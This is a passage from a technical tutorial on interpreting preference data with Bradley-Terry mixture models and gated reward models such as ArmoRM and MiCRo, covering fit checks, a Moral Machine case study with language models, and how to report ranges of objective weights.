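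Relabelling is a problem mainly when the scores are unknown. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) treats it as inherent in mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. If the scores are given, the helpfulness component uses the helpfulness scores, so it can't trade places with safety. If the scores have to be estimated, the two can trade places, and averaging over fits in which the labels have swapped would give Dan shares of 50% and 50%. If two objectives, such as "safety" and "harmlessness", have almost the same scores, the split between them would be arbitrary even when the scores are known, and the analyst should report their combined share.

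A prior is useful when an objective decides few verdicts. Suppose safety gaps are always large and no verdict assigned to safety goes to the less safe answer. A higher $\beta_{safe}$ then always fits slightly better, and the estimate grows without limit. A prior that makes sensitivities above, say, 5 unlikely prevents this. For the shares, adding one imaginary verdict per objective is a mild prior. It changes a share of 64.9% to 64.6% with 100 verdicts, and would change it to 62.4% with 10.

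### Can gate values be read as weights?

Reward models for chatbots often contain numbers that look like objective weights. A *gating network*, or gate, takes the prompt as input and outputs positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each objective or component. Most of these designs add the weighted scores together, although their name, "mixtures of experts", suggests that they select one.

An early and influential example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. It predicts an answer's ratings on 19 objectives, multiplies each by the gate's value for the prompt, and adds the results. They trained the gate on pairwise preferences with a single Bradley-Terry formula, so for score differences $d_k$ the model is

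$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(c \sum_k g_k(\text{prompt})\, d_k\Big),$$

where $g_k$ is the gate value and $c$ is a learned scale. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size. That was good evidence in 2024 that weights should depend on the prompt. It doesn't show that people weigh objectives as the gate does.

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is a weighted-sum rater. With gate values of 0.7 and 0.3, the chance of choosing A in the socket pair is 55% if $c$ is 1 and 88% if $c$ is 10. Dan's shares, also 0.7 and 0.3, give a 62% chance.

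Suppose we train a gate on unlimited verdicts from Dan on a single prompt. If the pairs are the four kinds of conflict pair from the auditor's design, the best-fitting gate values are 0.88 for helpfulness and 0.12 for safety. If the pairs differ in one objective at a time, by 2 or 8 points, the values are 0.75 and 0.25. In both cases, Dan's shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and his verdicts follow the same rule.

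ArmoRM also subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, because most of them were correlated with length. If the gate gives weights of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, and the multiples are 0.4 and 0.1, verbosity has an effective weight of −0.31 even though its gate value is zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, doesn't reduce ArmoRM's gate to one fixed direction, because the effective direction changes with the prompt.

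*PrefMoE* (2026) learns rewards from comparisons of recorded behaviour. Its gate takes each option as input instead of a shared prompt, so the two options in a pair can have different gate values, and there is no common weight to report. The zero point of each expert's rewards also matters again. If one expert's gate value is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, adding 10 to all of that expert's rewards shifts the comparison by 2 points in favour of A.

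Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, tested how well gate values explain the decisions of a gated reward model with 20 experts. For each expert, they took the pairs from Reddit discussions that had its highest gate values. The expert and the full model preferred the same answer 77.9% of the time. When the researchers instead ranked pairs by the gate value times the expert's score difference, agreement was 93.4%. An expert with a gate value of 0.9 that scores two answers almost equally contributes less to the model's decision than one with a gate value of 0.1 that separates them by 3 points.

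Part of that improvement is built in, because a large contribution to the total tends to agree with the total. Removing the expert changed the model's verdict in only about 8% of the top pairs under either ranking, so even an expert with a large gate value seldom determines the verdict alone. In another version, trained to have sparse and diverse gate values, agreement on the pairs with the highest gate values fell to 57.6%. The experts also need not match objectives that people would recognise. According to *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), conventional training leaves them entangled, and separating them reduces accuracy slightly.

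*MiCRo* is different because its gate is outside σ. Its likelihood is the one for fixed selection, with $\pi_k$ replaced by $f_k(\text{prompt})$ and the known scores replaced by learned ones. The gate values are therefore shares of comparisons, at least in principle. But training also favours even gate values, to keep one component from dominating, and this biases the shares towards equality. Suppose every pair is a conflict pair and the components make no mistakes, so the component behind each verdict can be inferred with certainty. With *MiCRo*'s setting, a component that decides 70% of verdicts would then get a gate value of 64%. The bias is stronger when the component is harder to infer from the verdicts.

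*MiCRo* then adapts the gate to a user's stated wishes, using 50 labelled examples per attribute. It raises each component's probability for the observed verdict to the power $1/\tau$, multiplies the result by the component's gate value, and rescales. At τ = 1 this is the first step of EM. With Dan's shares, a verdict for B in the socket pair would leave helpfulness with a probability of 22% at τ = 1 but 3% at τ = 0.5, so τ affects how decisive the gate looks.

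The researchers built some of the training data by converting the ratings on each dimension into verdicts and pooling the verdicts. Such data follow a selection model by construction, and the share of each dimension is known. On HelpSteer2, one of these datasets, the adapted model predicted 78.3% of test verdicts, compared with 76.3% for a single reward. This accuracy shows that the components are useful. To check the gate values, an analyst would compare them with the known shares.

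### Checking the fit

The auditor first checks the fit by simulation, drawing artificial verdicts from the fitted model, on the same pairs and in the same numbers, and fitting the model again. In the two-objective design, repeated refits should give helpfulness shares that centre on 70% with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If they centre somewhere else or split into two clusters, the estimate from the real verdicts isn't reliable. This checks whether the parameters could be recovered from the data if the model were true, but not whether the model is true.

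The auditor can fit the weighted sum and the selection model to some of the verdicts and compare the probabilities they give to the rest. The choice of pairs to hold out matters a great deal, even though conflict pairs seem the obvious test. The table shows Dan's chance of choosing the more helpful answer and the predictions of two weighted sums, both fitted to unlimited data from him.

| Pair | Dan | Weighted sum fitted to these four kinds | Weighted sum fitted to pairs that differ in one objective |
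|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more helpful, 1 less safe | 0.592 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| 6 more helpful, 1 less safe | 0.779 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 1 more helpful, 8 less safe | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.391 |
| 6 more helpful, 8 less safe | 0.698 | 0.725 | 0.697 |

The first weighted sum has weights of only 0.20 and 0.03 and comes within 5 points of Dan on all four kinds of pair. The auditor would need nearly 4,000 random held-out verdicts on these pairs for the selection model's lead in log-likelihood to reach twice its standard error. This weighted sum would also nearly pass the auditor's test for equal increases, because the larger helpfulness gap adds 22 points when the safety gap is small and 23 when it is large. Equal increases on these pairs are therefore evidence only against weighted sums with larger weights.

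Holding out whole kinds of pair works better. When one answer is 1 point more helpful and 8 points less safe than the other, a weighted sum fitted to pairs that differ in one objective predicts that Dan will choose it 39% of the time. He chooses it 51% of the time, and about 270 verdicts on that kind of pair would be enough to detect the difference.

Ordinary datasets may have too few conflict pairs for this. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports that helpfulness and correctness conflicted in 2.7% of 21,184 pairs from one dataset, or about 570 pairs, and that helpfulness and honesty conflicted in about 18% of pairs from another. At 2.7%, collecting the 4,000 conflict verdicts would require nearly 150,000 held-out comparisons.

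Another check is to refit the model separately to pairs with small score gaps and pairs with large ones. When a weighted sum is fitted to Dan's answers, the weights change with the size of the gaps, as the earlier examples showed. A change well beyond the standard errors is a sign that the raters aren't adding up weighted scores. Splitting by score difference is safe because the differences are fixed before the rater answers, whereas splitting by how one-sided the verdicts were would bias both fits.

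The same refit can show whether the shares are constant, but only if both groups include gaps large enough to separate share from sensitivity. If safety's estimated share is much higher in pairs with large safety gaps, the auditor should try pair-dependent selection.

### A worked case: language models and the Moral Machine

Chawla and colleagues ran most of these checks on one dataset. They had seven language models compare all pairs of 50 items in each of the four tasks. They gave every model each pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, several times each. One task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit, and for that task they also had human verdicts.

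The test of whether one utility per item could explain the choices measured how far each triple of items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C only 55% of the time, the deficit is 15 points. The test statistic is the average deficit over all triples, counting triples that satisfy the condition as zero. Sampling error alone makes this average positive, so interpreting it required knowing how large it would be for a rater with a single utility.

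They estimated that as follows:

1. Compute each item's Borda count.
2. Fit a non-decreasing curve that predicts the win rate in each pair from the difference in Borda counts. This allows for any shape of σ.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve, with the real number of comparisons for each pair.
4. Compare the real average deficit with the simulated ones.

The second step is an approximation that the paper justifies for scores that lie close together. When scores are widely spread, the same Borda difference can correspond to different utility differences. Before using the test, an analyst should run it on data simulated from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to see how often it rejects.

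The violations varied greatly in size. With wording and order held fixed, the average deficit exceeded its simulated value by 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on comparing the populations of cities. Both results are statistically significant, though the second would hardly matter to anyone estimating weights.

They then fitted a mixture with free scores, in which component $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

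$$\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}).$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the item's score and $\alpha_k$ is the component's guessing rate. They allowed up to five components, with a prior that favours fewer, and sampled from the posterior instead of running EM. Component labels swapped between samples, so they realigned the components with an algorithm that finds the best overall matching.

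To test whether such a fit can be trusted, they simulated data from the model and tried to recover the parameters. They report faithful recovery for up to four components and worse results for five, although the simulation grid they describe includes only one, two, three and five components. Recovery failed when guessing dominated and when many components had similar scores. In an example with five components, the estimated scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, but the estimated guessing rates were too low.

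They summarise each fit by an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$. It is 1 if one component has the entire share and 5 if five components have equal shares. Dan's two objectives, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, give 1.84. The next table shows these numbers for the Moral Machine alongside the excess violations of transitivity.

| Who chose | Effective number of components | Excess deficit, percentage points |
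|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (sampler converged poorly) | 3.9 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 |

The two columns don't match. The most striking case is Gemma 4 31B, whose choices violate the transitivity condition although the mixture finds only one component. The same happens in seven other combinations of model and task. One component can't produce such violations because, even with guessing at a constant rate, its win rate rises with the score difference. Something the mixture leaves out must cause the violations in these cases, perhaps correlated noise or selection that depends on the pair.

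At the other end, DeepSeek's 4.89 is almost the maximum the fit allows and lies in the range where recovery was poor. Its 95% interval is 4.86 to 4.91, but this is calculated on the assumption that the model and its limit of five components are correct.

For the human verdicts, the largest component (59%) favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second (26%) favors saving doctors, executives and people who cross legally. The third (15%) has no clear interpretation. These could be three groups of people or three considerations that the same people switch between. A language model's verdicts all come from one system, but because they are pooled across wordings and orders, a component could also be a reaction to the wording.

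A component may also be a mistake rather than an objective. In DeepSeek's comparisons of city populations, the largest component ranks Denver 41st of the 50 cities, and two others, with a combined share of 41%, rank it third. An analyst who sees only verdicts on answers to medical questions could easily mistake a false belief about a drug for a priority.

To test prediction, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, along with every comparison of those pairs. The mixture predicted the held-out comparisons at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on a task about radioactive half-lives. The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though the mixture had found two or more effective components for several models on those tasks. There is good evidence that mixtures describe these choices, but the number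 of components is much less certain than its intervals suggest.

### Reporting a set of weights

When the data don't determine a single value, the analyst can report every value they allow. For example, if a rater adds the weighted objectives, the error-free verdicts on the email and painkiller pairs put $w_{safe}/w_{help}$ between 2/3 and 4. If the weights sum to 1, $w_{safe}$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

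Such a set of weights can still settle many comparisons. If one answer is 3 points safer and 1 point less helpful, its advantage is $3w_{safe} - w_{help}$, which is positive throughout the range, so the rater should prefer it. If it is instead 1 point safer and 2 points less helpful, its advantage runs from −0.8 to +0.4, and the comparison is undecided. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* generalizes this check by using two linear programs to find the smallest and largest total advantage over all admissible weights, and it gives a verdict only if both have the same sign.

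The study's 80 evaluators came from MultiPref, a dataset in which raters compared answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. The study used up to four conflict pairs to narrow the range of each evaluator's possible weights, then predicted the same person's later verdicts from that person's own scores. It started from the Pareto rule, which picks an answer only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

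The elicited weights decided 110 more of the 4,847 later comparisons, a gain of 2.27 percentage points (95% interval 0.99 to 3.82). Of the 246 comparisons in which the evaluator had a preference but the Pareto rule gave no result, the weights decided 106 and left 140 undecided.

The 106 new verdicts were also much less reliable. Sixteen of them (15.1%) contradicted the evaluator, compared with 0.7% under the Pareto rule. Asking each evaluator about more conflict pairs, up to eight, reduced the number of new verdicts to 98, because more evaluators gave answers that no set of weights could fit, and the method then fell back on its starting point. The method treats every answer as exact, so a single mistaken answer can exclude the true weights. With noisy raters, it would be better to keep all weights whose likelihood is close to the maximum.

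People can also declare a set of allowed weights in advance. For HUMAINE, a dataset with four criteria, the study required each weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4. This raised the share of comparisons with a verdict from 78.0% to 80.5%, and 3.9% of the new verdicts contradicted the rater. Allowing the weight on trust, ethics and safety to reach 0.55 removed the verdict from all 238 comparisons in which that criterion opposed the other three. The wider set produces fewer verdicts, but it avoids overruling that criterion based on an assumption about its weight.

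Replacing each evaluator's own criterion scores in MultiPref with the average of three other people's raised the Pareto rule's disagreement with the evaluator from 0.6% to 28.8% on the same 2,707 comparisons. A halo effect may explain part of this increase, since people's own scores may follow from their overall verdict. The result is still evidence against using one set of scores for all raters, which had seemed reasonable based on the small sample in *JudgeProfile*.

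Forcing a verdict can hide that nobody has chosen the weights. The study gave six language models exact comparisons on five criteria and forbade them to weigh or count the criteria. With reasoning switched off, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model picked the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria. An analyst fitting a weighted sum to those verdicts would find roughly equal weights and might mistake them for a considered judgment. Reasoning models followed the rule almost perfectly on comparisons of this kind. But when the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 44% of conflicts, usually without stating why one criterion should outweigh another.

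Shares can also be reported as a set of possible values. If the sensitivities can take any positive value, a 62% preference for A on the socket pair alone shows only that helpfulness decided between 24% and 100% of verdicts. The range is much narrower with two kinds of pair, each with a gap of 8 on one objective and none on the other. If fixed selection holds and raters toss a coin when their objective is tied, Dan's 85% and 65% imply that helpfulness has a share of at least 70% and safety at least 30%, so the shares must be exactly 70% and 30%. With 200 verdicts on each kind of pair, sampling error widens the range for helpfulness to about 60% to 84%.

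The auditor's report should therefore state the model along with the number. For Dan's colleagues it might read: "If raters pick one objective per comparison, with the same probabilities for every pair, they based 70% of their verdicts on helpfulness (95% interval 65% to 75%). We give no exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, because a weighted sum predicted verdicts on held-out pairs worse than this model did, and its weights changed with the size of the score differences."
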